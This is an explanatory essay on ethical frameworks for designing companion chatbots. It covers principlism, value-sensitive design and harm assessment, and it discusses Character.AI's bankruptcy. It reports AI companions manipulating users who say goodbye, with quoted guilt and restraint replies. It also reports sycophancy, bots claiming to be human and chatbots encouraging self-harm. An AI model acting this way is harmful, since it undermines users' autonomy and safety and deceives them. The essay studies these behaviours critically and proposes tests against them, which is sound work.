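# Ethical frameworks for designing companion chatbots: principles, value-sensitive design and harm assessment

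## What companion chatbots are and what their designers decide

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI system whose main purpose is to meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. People use products such as Replika, Character.AI and Nomi for friendship, comfort, romance and play. *Explaining companion chatbot* (Rijo, 2026) contrasts them with general assistants such as ChatGPT, where the session closes after a question is answered, because a companion keeps the same character across conversations and stores what the user has told it. Many users treat these conversations as a relationship, and the ethics of companion design concerns how companies ought to design the chatbot's side of it.

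### Kinds of companion

In *All too human?*, the philosopher Henry Shevlin calls these systems Social AI and sorts them by the kind of persona they present. With an open persona, the user chooses the personality and appearance, as on Replika. A defined persona is set in advance, as with Microsoft's XiaoIce or the fictional characters on Character.AI. A real persona imitates an actual person, living or dead, and so involves someone who may never have used the app.

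Shevlin also sorts the systems by who makes them and for what purpose. Companies build commercial companions and market them as friends or partners. Hobbyists build community-driven ones, often on language models that anyone can download, and these come with less scrutiny and fewer safeguards. Shevlin calls it indirect use when people seek company from a system built for another purpose, such as a tutor or a therapy bot.

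ChatGPT falls outside Shevlin's strict definition because OpenAI neither built nor marketed it as a friend, and because it could not remember enough of a long conversation to sustain a relationship. The second reason is weaker now that chatbots keep long-term records of their users. Other writers reject the first. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, count as a companion any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. The Joint Commission on Technology and Science, in *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for the Virginia legislature, concluded that policy should not distinguish chatbots designed as companions from those that people happen to use that way. It cited a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support used a product marketed for companionship.

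Yet JCOTS also reported a test in which general chatbots responded appropriately to adolescent mental health emergencies more than 80% of the time, and companion chatbots 22.2% of the time. This gap suggests that a product's purpose still matters to its safety. The narrow definition is therefore worth keeping, although the makers of general assistants face most of the same design decisions.

### History and present use

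Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, the ancestor of these products, at MIT between 1964 and 1966. The program used pattern matching to turn what a person typed into questions. It was very simple, but Shevlin notes that many students found it easy to talk to and told it quite personal things. Progress was slow for decades afterwards. Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in 2014, and the start-up Luka launched Replika in 2017. Today's chatbots produce their text with large language models, which grew out of the transformer, a network design introduced the same year as Replika. These models reached the general public with ChatGPT in November 2022. Character.AI, whose founders had worked on Google's LaMDA model, opened at about the same time.

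Estimates of current use in the United States range from 4% of adults to 35%, and much of the spread probably comes from how the questions were worded. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 and found that about half used chatbots at all (*Americans and AI 2026*). Ten per cent used them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*). Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*).

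The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey that Elon University ran in May, gives a much larger figure, 27% of adult internet users. The center counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one purpose on a list that included amusement. Of this group, two thirds had used AI to entertain themselves, 20% had turned to it when lonely and 9% had used it for romantic chat. Those who had turned to it when lonely make up about 5% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure for companionship. In the same group, 83% had used ChatGPT and 8% had used Character.AI.

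Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (2026) reports that 35% of adults had ever tried a companion app and 8% called themselves frequent users, though some respondents may have had ChatGPT in mind. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Wenn der neue Freund einem Konzern gehört* (2026) cites a German survey in which a third of 15- to 22-year-olds had used AI as an emotional companion.

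### How a company builds one

A companion chatbot is built around a large language model, a program that developers train on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. Building one from scratch is expensive, but a company can instead adapt an open-weight model, which its maker has published for others to download. Character.AI switched from its own models to open-weight ones to save money, according to its chief executive's court declaration, which 404 Media reported and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) summarised.

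Further training shapes how the model replies. Developers give it sample conversations to imitate, or ask people to rate alternative replies and then adjust the model toward the replies those people prefer. JCOTS identifies this step as one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Raters who enjoy agreement will reward sycophantic replies.

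The character is mostly text. Before each reply, the company's software puts a persona prompt in front of the conversation. This prompt is a standing description of the companion's name, history, way of talking and limits, and changing it produces a different companion even if the model stays the same.

Memory works similarly. A language model keeps no record of one conversation when the next begins, so the software saves notes about the user, finds those relevant to each new message and adds them to the prompt. The company decides what kinds of details the software saves. Suppose a user writes that her interview went badly. The model receives the persona prompt, a saved note that she had an interview on Tuesday, another that her father thinks little of her career, the last few exchanges and the new message. Its reply may read as though a friend had been thinking about her all week.

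The company adds a voice or an animated figure to this core, along with notifications that prompt the user to return to the app. Some products also have daily login streaks, points, or unlockable clothes for the avatar.

The company also needs a measure of success to compare versions of the product. One obvious candidate is time spent, though it counts an hour of comfort the same as an hour of compulsive use. Knox and colleagues note that XiaoIce's developers explicitly optimised it for engagement. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* reports that a former chief executive of Character.AI put average use at 80 minutes a day, close to YouTube's 84.

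Designers also face financial pressure. Character.AI spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. It introduced adverts in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. These give the company a reason to keep people in the app, although each extra message also adds to its computing bill. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

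### The decisions with moral weight

Most of the ethical argument about companion chatbots concerns a few design decisions. One is what the chatbot will say about its own nature and feelings. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips collected chatbots' answers to the question "Are you human?" in November 2026. One Character.AI character answered "Yes, I am." A chatbot on another service, Nastia, described itself as "not quite human" but "very much alive". An Oscar Wilde chatbot also claimed to be human, though a user who has chosen to talk to Oscar Wilde may well take that as part of the game. Shevlin distinguishes this kind of make-believe from sincere belief that the system has a mind, and thinks that many users' reports point to sincere belief.

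When designers decide what the product remembers, they affect users' privacy as well as the product's warmth. In the Elon survey, 39% of the people counted as companion users had told AI things they would not tell other people, but only 31% had a lot of trust or complete trust that their conversations were private. Character.AI's bankruptcy has since put such conversations up for sale. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reported that 42 attorneys general were trying to stop the sale, and that the $10 million deal proposed before the auction placed no privacy limits on the buyer.

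Designers decide how a chatbot responds when a user signs off. It can accept the goodbye or try to make the user feel guilty for leaving. JCOTS lists simulated distress ("I'll miss you") and hard-to-find exit buttons among the features that may contribute to dependence. Twenty-seven per cent of the Elon group felt that their chatbot at times wanted to keep them talking.

A chatbot's response to distress can have far greater consequences. JCOTS describes a study of over 390,000 messages from 19 people who reported severe psychological harm after long chatbot use. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10%. Because the study covered only people who reported severe harm, these percentages are a poor guide to what happens with ordinary users, but they show that chatbots sometimes encourage or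 facilitate self-harm. Designers have to decide whether the system should instead change its tone, offer a crisis line, bring in a person or end the role-play.

Designers also decide who may use the product and how strictly to enforce that limit. Families have sued Character.AI, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using it, and regulators have pressed the company to verify users' ages. Knox and colleagues note that xAI's Grok app offered a character for sexually explicit role-play while it was reportedly rated for users as young as 12.

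Lastly, a company can change a companion or discontinue it. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments about romantic AI companions, mostly on ChatGPT, surveyed 43 people and conducted 13 interviews. Participants found new models and new guardrails more disruptive to their relationships than the opinions of friends or the public. They were committed members of companion communities, so they probably felt the changes more than most users would. Replika's users had the same problem in 2023, when the company removed erotic role-play. In the broader Elon sample, 38% said they would feel a personal loss if they could no longer interact with AI (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026).

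Character.AI told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind down the platform if no workable bid arrived, and that they could export their data or delete their accounts. It later announced Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the winning bidder in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The deal covers 21 million user accounts and is due before the court at a hearing in December, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

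### What counts as harm

Judging any of these decisions requires a definition of harm. According to Knox and colleagues, a companion harms someone, whether its user or another person, if it leaves them worse off overall than they would have been either without the companion or with a more responsibly designed one.

The second comparison matters because a companion can improve a user's life and still harm him. A lonely man's life might go at 4 out of 10 with no companion, 5 with one that sulks whenever he sees friends, and 7 with the same companion without the sulking. He is one point better off than with no companion, but two points worse off than he would be without the sulking. A company therefore cannot answer the charge of harm by showing that its users are happier than they were before.

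Knox and colleagues add that a mere failure to benefit is not a harm. Suppose the companion never sulks, and the better design would have reached 7 by prompting the man to ring his brother. He is again two points short, but this seems more like a missed benefit than an injury. Because the comparison alone does not distinguish the two cases, a designer who uses the definition also needs an account of which improvements the user was owed.

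The definition also requires strong evidence, because calling something a harm means claiming that the chatbot caused it. In the Elon survey, 77% of companion users said they often or sometimes felt better after interacting with AI, and 16% said they felt worse. Neither number measures harm, because respondents could not know how they would have fared without the chatbot or with a better one.

### Five approaches to design

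Calling a companion "more responsibly designed" presupposes a standard of responsible design, and the literature offers five main ways to set one. Some designers start from a few general principles, such as beneficence and autonomy, and narrow each until it gives them a definite requirement. Designers who use value-sensitive design identify the values of everyone the product affects, including people who never use it, and take those values into account in conceptual, empirical and technical work. A third group of writers starts with what people need to live well, such as autonomy, competence and close ties with others, and asks whether the companion supports those needs and makes for a good relationship. Harm-first analysis starts with a list of the ways a companion can injure people and works back to the features that cause the injury. Advocates of restriction would limit human-like features,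 such as first-person feeling and endearments, for all users, for minors or in especially risky situations.

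## Designing from general principles

Designers who start from general principles take their method from medical ethics. The method, called principlism, is to reason from a short list of principles that people with different moral theories can accept. The best-known list comes from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a textbook by the American bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. They argue that doctors should respect patients' own choices (autonomy), do good (beneficence), avoid doing harm (non-maleficence) and share benefits and burdens fairly (justice).

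### From medicine to AI

The principles grew out of research scandals such as the Tuskegee Syphilis Study, in which US government researchers left Black men with the disease untreated. These abuses led to the Belmont Report of 1978, as Mittelstadt recounts in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). The report treated doing good and avoiding harm as one principle, which Beauchamp and Childress split in two, according to *Gain-of-Function Research*. The split is useful for companion chatbots because one app can comfort most of its users and still push a few towards self-harm. A designer working with two principles has to justify that harm separately rather than simply subtract it from the comfort.

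None of the four principles is absolute. In *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, Furlan traces this to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that a moral duty can be overridden only by another duty, and still counts when it is. On this view, a designer who overrides a user's wishes to keep him alive still has a duty to respect those wishes, and so should override them as little as possible.

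AI ethics adopted the list as declarations of principles multiplied. By 2019 at least 84 initiatives had published principles for AI. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) compared six such documents to see whether they agreed, including the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montreal Declaration and a House of Lords report. Each was less than three years old, concerned AI's effect on society as a whole, and came from a reputable body of at least national scope. Together the six contained 47 principles.

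Floridi and Cowls compared the 47 principles with the four from medicine and found that most of them fitted. All six documents also called for people to be able to understand how AI systems reach decisions and to hold someone responsible for them. This demand did not fit the four, so Floridi and Cowls made it a fifth principle, explicability. The AI4People project had already proposed the same five in November 2018, in a paper with Floridi as lead author.

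The six documents agree less closely than the result suggests. Floridi and Cowls acknowledge that the documents often used similar words for different things, and that all six came from Western liberal democracies or from initiatives with global scope. In *From What to How* (2019), Morley, Floridi and colleagues compared the AI4People list with later ones from the European Commission, the OECD and Beijing. They called the emerging consensus fragile because the lists have gaps and their terms do not quite match.

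### What the five principles ask of a companion

In the six documents, beneficence covers well-being, the common good, human dignity and the preservation of the planet. It might require a company that makes a companion chatbot to help a lonely user connect with other people, for instance by having the chatbot rehearse a difficult phone call with him. But comforting a user now can make him less independent later. A user who dreads a party will feel better tonight if the chatbot agrees that he should stay in, but a year of such evenings may leave him with nobody else to talk to. Agreeing with him and encouraging him to go would each do him some good, so the principle of beneficence does not determine how the chatbot should respond.

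Under non-maleficence, Floridi and Cowls found privacy in five of the six sets, along with warnings about misuse. They also noticed that the documents don't make clear whether the developers or the machines are supposed to avoid harm. A companion company has to address both, by not selling what users confide and by stopping the chatbot from encouraging suicidal thoughts. Shevlin thinks the principle requires firm guardrails against such encouragement. But if the chatbot answers every mention of despair with a hotline number, it may protect one user and silence another who only wanted to talk about a bad week.

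In this framework, autonomy means that people choose which decisions to hand over to a machine and can take them back. A user should therefore be able to easily end a conversation, erase what the app has stored about her and delete her account. Autonomy conflicts with well-being when what the user freely wants is bad for her. Shevlin's examples are a user who seeks encouragement for self-destructive behaviour and one who wants a sympathetic listener for radical political views.

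The documents use "justice" to mean sharing the benefits of AI, removing discrimination, and protecting forms of solidarity such as mutual insurance. One clear requirement for a companion company is to give free users the same crisis protections as paying users. Choosing a business model is harder. A flat subscription may weaken the company's incentive to keep people chatting, but it excludes lonely people who cannot pay. Advertising would let them use the service for free, but it rewards the company for keeping them there longer.

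Explicability covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. Users of a companion app could reasonably expect to see what it has saved about them and to know who answers for its behaviour. But if the companion explained mid-conversation that it had asked about a user's mother because of a note saved in March, it would spoil the experience the user came for, so a settings page is probably a better place for this information.

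Shevlin argues for principlism on the grounds that these five principles, if strictly followed in design and deployment, could prevent most of the harms he lists, from manipulation to the loss of social skills. He also names three difficulties for any attempt to align companions with human values. First, a language model's output is partly random, so designers cannot fully constrain it. In one case he cites, a researcher wrote of suffering and threatened suicide if Replika would not let go, and the chatbot still tried to dissuade the researcher from deleting the app. Second, there is little evidence on well-being, especially over long periods, so developers do not know which relationships help which users. Third, autonomy and well-being conflict, and he thinks designers will have to settle these conflicts largely by context.

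### Specification and balancing

Principlists have two methods for getting from a principle to a decision. Beauchamp (2003), in *Methods and principles in biomedical ethics*, defines specification as making a general norm less indeterminate, so that it can guide action, while keeping the moral commitment in the original. The philosopher Henry Richardson, who named the method, set three conditions for it, which Furlan lays out:

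1. Whatever satisfies the narrower norm also satisfies the broader one.
2. The narrower norm adds substance, by stating such things as who must act, what they must do, when, where, how and towards whom. Merely carving out an exception is not enough.
3. The additions are relevant to the norm.

Furlan's example starts with respect for autonomy and narrows it to a more specific duty. When patients become incompetent, doctors must follow their advance directives, the written instructions they gave for that situation while still competent. A doctor can act on this duty without further philosophical analysis.

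Specification can also remove a conflict between principles. When a patient refuses a treatment that would help him, autonomy and beneficence seem to conflict. Adding clauses to these principles about whether he is competent and how large and certain the benefit is may show that they do not conflict in his case.

Balancing is for conflicts that remain. Beauchamp and Childress describe a doctor who has promised to take her son to the library but has a patient who needs her to stay late, an example that *Compassionate Principlism* reproduces. She considers whether the library can wait and whether a colleague could cover. If the patient is likely to die without her, the patient's need outweighs the promise. Beauchamp and Childress use balancing to judge particular cases and specification to develop policies.

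A company that runs a companion chatbot needs mostly policies, because the chatbot answers too quickly, and in too many conversations, for anyone to deliberate over each one. Designers therefore have to do much of the weighing between principles beforehand and write down the result, for example in a model specification, which sets out how the model should behave. Richardson would welcome this, since he considers intuitive balancing arbitrary. Critics reply that specifying a principle hides the same weighing, because someone who adds a clause to autonomy so that it no longer clashes with beneficence has already decided which should yield. *Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) argues that neither balancing nor specification can work without a theory of what is good for people, which principlism lacks.

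### A goodbye at 2 a.m.

Suppose a user tells her companion chatbot at 2 a.m. that she should get some sleep, and says goodnight. The principle "respect autonomy" gives the designer little help in deciding how the chatbot should reply. One designer might think it should let her go, while another might think a warm plea to stay also respects her autonomy, since she is free to ignore it.

According to the summary in *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists*, the principle of respect for autonomy has a negative side, which forbids placing controlling constraints on other people's autonomous actions, and a positive side, which requires informing people and fostering their own decisions. The negative side is the relevant one here. The designer then adds Richardson's clauses, which specify who has the duty, when it applies and what it forbids. The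 resulting rule is that once a user signals that she is leaving, the company must not pressure her to stay, through either the chatbot or the app around it.

The rule meets the three conditions reasonably well. It respects her choice by letting her go, and its clauses about timing and pressure are substantive and relevant. But if she says goodbye at 2 a.m. after spending the two hours describing a wish to die, non-maleficence requires more than a friendly goodnight, so the rule needs another clause that sends such conversations to a crisis procedure. Some messages will still be ambiguous, and for these the designer has to weigh the risk of asking against the risk of not asking. A single direct question about her safety intrudes a little on a tired user who meant only goodnight, but not asking could lead to a death, which seems a good reason to ask.

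The word "pressure" is still vague, and research on companion apps can help to define it.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, audited six apps. They had a GPT model play the user for four exchanges, then sent one of a set of ordinary goodbyes, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the reply. They collected 200 replies per app, and two people sorted them.

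Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which its makers designed for mental health and wellness, produced no manipulative replies. This shows that a company can build a conversational app that lets users leave without manipulating them, but not that doing so is profitable.

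The researchers found six tactics. The rarest, at 3% of manipulative replies, was to continue as though the user had not said goodbye. They tested the other five in an experiment with 1,161 adults, who chatted for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of the five manipulative ones. After that, they could end the conversation with a prominent button or stay for up to ten more minutes.

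A separate experiment measured the harm to the company. In it, 1,137 people saw a goodbye and a reply from an imaginary app, then answered questions that included whether they would consider giving up the app. The table combines the audit with both experiments. The audit column adds up to more than 100% when the sixth tactic is included, because some replies used more than one tactic.

| Reply to the goodbye | Wording in the experiments | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent after the goodbye | Seconds spent after the goodbye | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
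|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "Goodbye and take care" (a cooler version in the last experiment) | – | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
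| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral reply did. The largest reported effect was up to 14 times the engagement, but the ratio is that high partly because people who got a neutral reply sent almost nothing. The most effective tactic added about three messages and 82 seconds.

Participants rated their curiosity, anger, guilt and enjoyment. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why they stayed longer or sent more messages. Curiosity did when the chatbot hinted at something still to come. Angrier participants sent more messages across all the tactics but did not stay longer, perhaps because they were telling the chatbot off. Guilt might matter more to someone who has confided in a companion for a year than to participants who had met the chatbot 15 minutes earlier.

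The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply. People restated their intention to leave in 75% of these conversations and were polite about it in 43%. Just after Jessie grabbed one participant by the arm, the participant offered to come back after eight that evening.

A third experiment, with 1,160 people, tested only the hint of something more to say. The hint worked equally well after five and 15 minutes of chatting. In the 15-minute group, it raised curiosity from 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at about 57.

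These results support the autonomy argument for the rule against pressure, because people who wrote that they were leaving stayed anyway and did not enjoy it more. The experiments do not show that the replies damaged anyone's sleep, mood or friendships, because the researchers measured none of these and the participants were paid and new to the chatbot. The rule also has a limited reach, since only about a quarter of users in a preliminary study of three apps said goodbye before leaving. The others closed the app, and for them the company's notifications matter more than how the chatbot responds to a goodbye.

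### From the rule to a test

The designer can use the six tactics to turn the rule into a product requirement. When a user says goodbye, the chatbot's next reply must accept it. The reply may not ask a question, open a new subject, hint at something to come, express hurt or need, or act out physical restraint. If the user needs to know something, such as a reminder she asked for, the reply gives it in full so that she does not have to write back. The app sends no notification until the next day. Conversations that show signs of danger go to the crisis procedure.

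The requirement rightly does not depend on intent. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of companion apps, uses an established definition of dark patterns, or manipulative interfaces, that covers designs that benefit the designer at the user's expense, whether or not anyone meant them to. De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether the farewells came from developers' instructions or emerged from training, but the user is under the same pressure in either case.

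A company can model its release test on the audit. It runs 200 conversations that end in a goodbye, varying the characters, the wording and the time of day, and gives the replies to two people who do not work on the product to check. If they find even one forbidden reply, the company does not release the product. Flourish would probably have passed, since it produced no manipulative replies in 200, while Chai, which had the fewest of the other five, produced 27.

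Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, because of the randomness that Shevlin describes. If a chatbot produces no forbidden replies in 200 independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1.5%, a limit estimated by dividing three by the number of trials. On an app with a million goodbyes a day, that could still mean up to 15,000 bad replies. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean trials, which is practical when a model plays the user, although people or another model must then grade far more replies. To address Shevlin's first difficulty with this test, the company must therefore decide how many failures it will tolerate.

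His second difficulty, the thin evidence on well-being, hardly arises when a user says goodbye, because a designer does not need long-term data to know that a user who says she is leaving wants to leave. In this respect the goodbye is an unusually easy case for principlism. Rules that rest on beneficence depend more on evidence about well-being. A rule that the companion should encourage users to see their friends, for example, assumes that such encouragement works and that the designer knows for whom.

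Some cases are still hard to judge under this requirement. The interview study *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describes a companion that told a student leaving for school to enjoy his day and added that it wanted to hear that night how the day had gone. The message accepts the goodbye but also encourages him to return that night. A friend might write the same thing. The requirement as drafted allows the message, but a company worried about dependence might want a stricter one.

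Another participant told his companion that he felt a bit down, and its reply cheered him up. The conversation could have ended there, but the companion asked him to describe the feeling further and told him, "I've got all the time for you." He had not said goodbye, so the rule did not apply. A company could pass the farewell test and still recover the lost minutes by having the chatbot coax users to keep talking before they think of leaving.

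Role-play raises a different problem, because a user who has asked for a possessive vampire may enjoy being told he cannot leave the castle. A flat ban on restraint would override that choice, which the principle is supposed to protect. The designer could add a clause that lets the chatbot play the scene as long as the user does, but requires it to stop once he steps out of character. The graders would then have to judge when that happens.

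There is no obvious point at which to stop adding clauses like these. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart held that rules are open-textured, meaning that someone always has to interpret how they apply to a new case. Furlan defends the stronger view that no finite list of rules can capture what morality requires. This is a practical problem for chatbots. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots* reports that they are less predictable than a checkbox or an unsubscribe page, and a new model may well use a seventh tactic to make people stay. The test should therefore ask graders whether a reply puts pressure on the user, and give them the six tactics as examples.

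### Abstraction and enforcement

Mittelstadt accepts that AI ethics has converged on principles like those of medicine, but doubts that they will work as well in AI. Doctors share the aim of improving their patients' health and owe patients a legal duty of loyalty, whereas the staff of an AI company owe that duty mainly to shareholders. Medicine has also developed standards of good practice over centuries, while AI developers come from many fields with no common tradition. Ethics committees, precedents and licensing boards help doctors apply principles in their daily work, and negligent doctors can be sued or lose their licence.

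*What Do We Teach to Engineering Students* offers one reply, which is that Beauchamp and Childress took their principles from common morality, and common morality applies to engineers as much as to doctors. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the principles are valid only in hospitals. But Mittelstadt's main complaint is about missing institutions, which common morality does not supply.

The first half of his objection is that words such as "fairness" and "dignity" are too abstract to guide anyone, and hide disagreements that surface only when people try to apply them. The natural reply is that specification is meant to solve this problem. The goodbye example partly supports this reply, since it turns "respect autonomy" into a test that an app can fail.

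Mittelstadt anticipates part of this, arguing that agreement on a principle does not extend to the requirements derived from it, so each step needs its own justification. A company could specify autonomy as the user's ability to close the app at any time. It too would have followed the method, yet its app could meet every goodbye with a guilt trip and still pass. Richardson's three conditions do not clearly rule this out. The evidence against it is that many of Jessie's users kept typing while repeating that they wanted to go, even though the exit button was in front of them. When there are facts and arguments for choosing between rival versions, specification answers the objection that principles are too abstract. The company should not make that choice alone.

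The second half of the objection is that nobody enforces the principles. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis which found that simply having a code of ethics has no discernible effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only when organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. Professional bodies in computing can expel a member, but the member can go on working, because programmers generally need no licence. Making the code more precise would not fix this, since an engineer who has the farewell requirement in writing can still lose the argument to a manager who cites data on session lengths.

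Customers might do the enforcing instead. In the last experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people who saw the needy or coercive replies were much readier to quit the app, to warn others and to say that the company deserved to be sued. Hinting that the chatbot had more to say kept people longest, yet it provoked none of these reactions. Participants rated the hint as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but they did not mind enough to leave. If real customers behave the same way, market pressure will lead companies to drop the crude tactics and keep the effective one. A 2026 summary of the research by the HBS AI Institute, in *The Prompt*, offers some hope. It reports that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation when they perceive a manipulative intent, though this protects only those who perceive it.

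Companies can also check their own products before release. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes internal audits that look for failures to meet the company's declared principles and treat them as risks. The farewell test would fit well into such an audit, and a company that ran it in good faith would probably improve its product. But the same company would write the test, grade it and decide what to do about a bad result.

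Mittelstadt's 2019 account of the law is partly out of date. Families have sued Character.AI over their children's deaths, so a companion company may at least have to answer in court for what its chatbot does. De Freitas and colleagues argue that manipulative farewells match the US Federal Trade Commission's description of dark patterns and the manipulative techniques named in the EU's AI Act. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) reports that lawmakers in nearly every US state have introduced bills on chatbot safety in the past two years. Most of these bills would require companies to remind users that they are talking to a machine.

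Reminding users that they are talking to an AI would do little to stop a chatbot from pressuring them to stay when they say goodbye. The researchers had told everyone who talked to Jessie that Jessie was an AI, and the tactics still worked. Michal Luria of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whom Karpas interviewed, similarly says of the bills that very few users are unaware that they are talking to a chatbot, and that knowing it does not change how they respond. A law against pressuring users as they leave would address the problem more directly. Its drafters would need something like the farewell requirement, because a court cannot readily fine a company for failing to "respect autonomy". Even a specific rule would still need a regulator to enforce it and a penalty that would make a company give up the extra 82 seconds.

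## Value-sensitive design and the people affected

A company that decides on its own what a principle requires can pick the interpretation that suits it. In value-sensitive design, designers first find out whom the product will affect and what those people care about, and then use the answers to design its features. Batya Friedman of the University of Washington and her colleagues have been developing the method since the mid-1990s, and designers have used it on products ranging from web browsers to implanted heart devices. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) defines values as whatever matters to people in their lives, especially ethically. This definition covers both a lonely man's wish for company and his sister's wish that he keep her secrets.

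### How the method works

Friedman, Kahn and Borning's *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* divides value-sensitive design into conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. In the conceptual part, designers work out whom the product affects, which values are at stake and what each value means. In the empirical part, they study people through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments. In the technical part, they examine how a particular design supports or hinders a value.

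Designers repeat the three parts because what they learn in one can change the others. Suppose a team defines privacy as keeping conversations safe from hackers. Users then say in interviews they worry more about a flatmate overhearing, and the engineers notice that the chatbot's voice mode reads saved memories aloud. The team now needs a wider definition of privacy and a different voice mode.

Direct stakeholders use the system, while indirect stakeholders are affected by it but rarely or never use it. A companion chatbot's indirect stakeholders include the user's partner and children, and any friend whose troubles the user describes to it. Friedman and colleagues want designers to explain why they include or leave out each group, and to be open about their own values and those of the project.

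These people's values will sometimes conflict, and it helps to know what kind of conflict it is. In *Design for values*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2024) lists four things stakeholders can disagree about: whether a value is relevant, how much it matters, what it means and what it requires in the case at hand. A mother and her teenage daughter may agree that the daughter's safety matters but disagree about whether it requires the mother to read the daughter's chats.

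Design teams can choose between features using a procedure called value dams and flows. They first discard every option that even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly object to (the dams). From the rest, they favour the options that many people like (the flows). One research team showed heart patients rough mock-ups of ways to secure an implanted device, including a medical bracelet and a tattooed password, and ruled out the ones that patients found objectionable. Another team used dams to decide when a phone safety app should not collect data about teenagers and pass it to their parents. Friedman and colleagues report that researchers have set the dam at about 7–10% of stakeholders, but call the right threshold an open research question.

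### From values to requirements

An engineer who learns that users value privacy still does not know what to build. Van de Poel (2013), in *Translating Values into Design Requirements*, introduced the values hierarchy to fill this gap. It has a value at the top, norms for respecting it in a particular setting in the middle, and design requirements at the bottom. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on digital farming, applies the hierarchy to autonomy. One norm is to refrain from steering users' decisions. The requirements are to show users every available option, inform them about the rival options and set out the pros and cons.

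This resembles specification, but the links between steps are looser than Richardson's conditions allow. The IoF2020 guide treats each step as a translation that can go wrong. For example, an app could list every option and its drawbacks but still steer users toward one option by putting it on a large green button.

A designer can also work backward from an existing requirement by asking what purpose it serves. A team that asked this about daily login streaks might find that the streaks serve the company's wish for return visits but no value that users had mentioned.

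How the team defines a value affects the design. Van de Poel distinguishes three conceptions of privacy, which would lead to different kinds of memory in a companion chatbot. Suppose a user has told her chatbot about her drinking. If privacy means secrecy, the company should store as little as possible and delete it after a while. If privacy means control, she should decide what the chatbot keeps and be able to change her mind. If privacy means contextual integrity, information should go only where it fits the setting in which someone shared it. The chatbot could then mention her drinking when she talks about her health, but not when she asks it to entertain her friends.

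Van de Poel describes four ways to proceed when two values conflict. Designers can score the options on a common scale and choose the best. They can set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets all of them. They can specify one of the values differently, but still adequately, so that the two no longer conflict. Or they can invent something new, such as a companion that keeps its memories on the user's phone so that the company never holds them.

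### A companion for lonely people

*Guiding the Release of Safer E2E Conversational AI through Value Sensitive Design* (Bergman, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2022) applies value-sensitive design to chatbots that talk freely about any subject. Three of its seven authors worked at Meta. Its running example is a hypothetical companion chatbot for lonely people. The chatbot would always be available, but it might record conversations without telling users. It might also make users dependent on it, less motivated to see other people and less tolerant of human impatience.

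Some of the conflicts they identify are between values. The company could build a better artificial friend by weakening privacy protections and collecting more intimate conversations, which would trade privacy for relief from loneliness. Values that do not clash directly still compete for money and staff. In other conflicts, one group may bear the burdens while another benefits, or a user may give up private information now in the hope of a better companion later.

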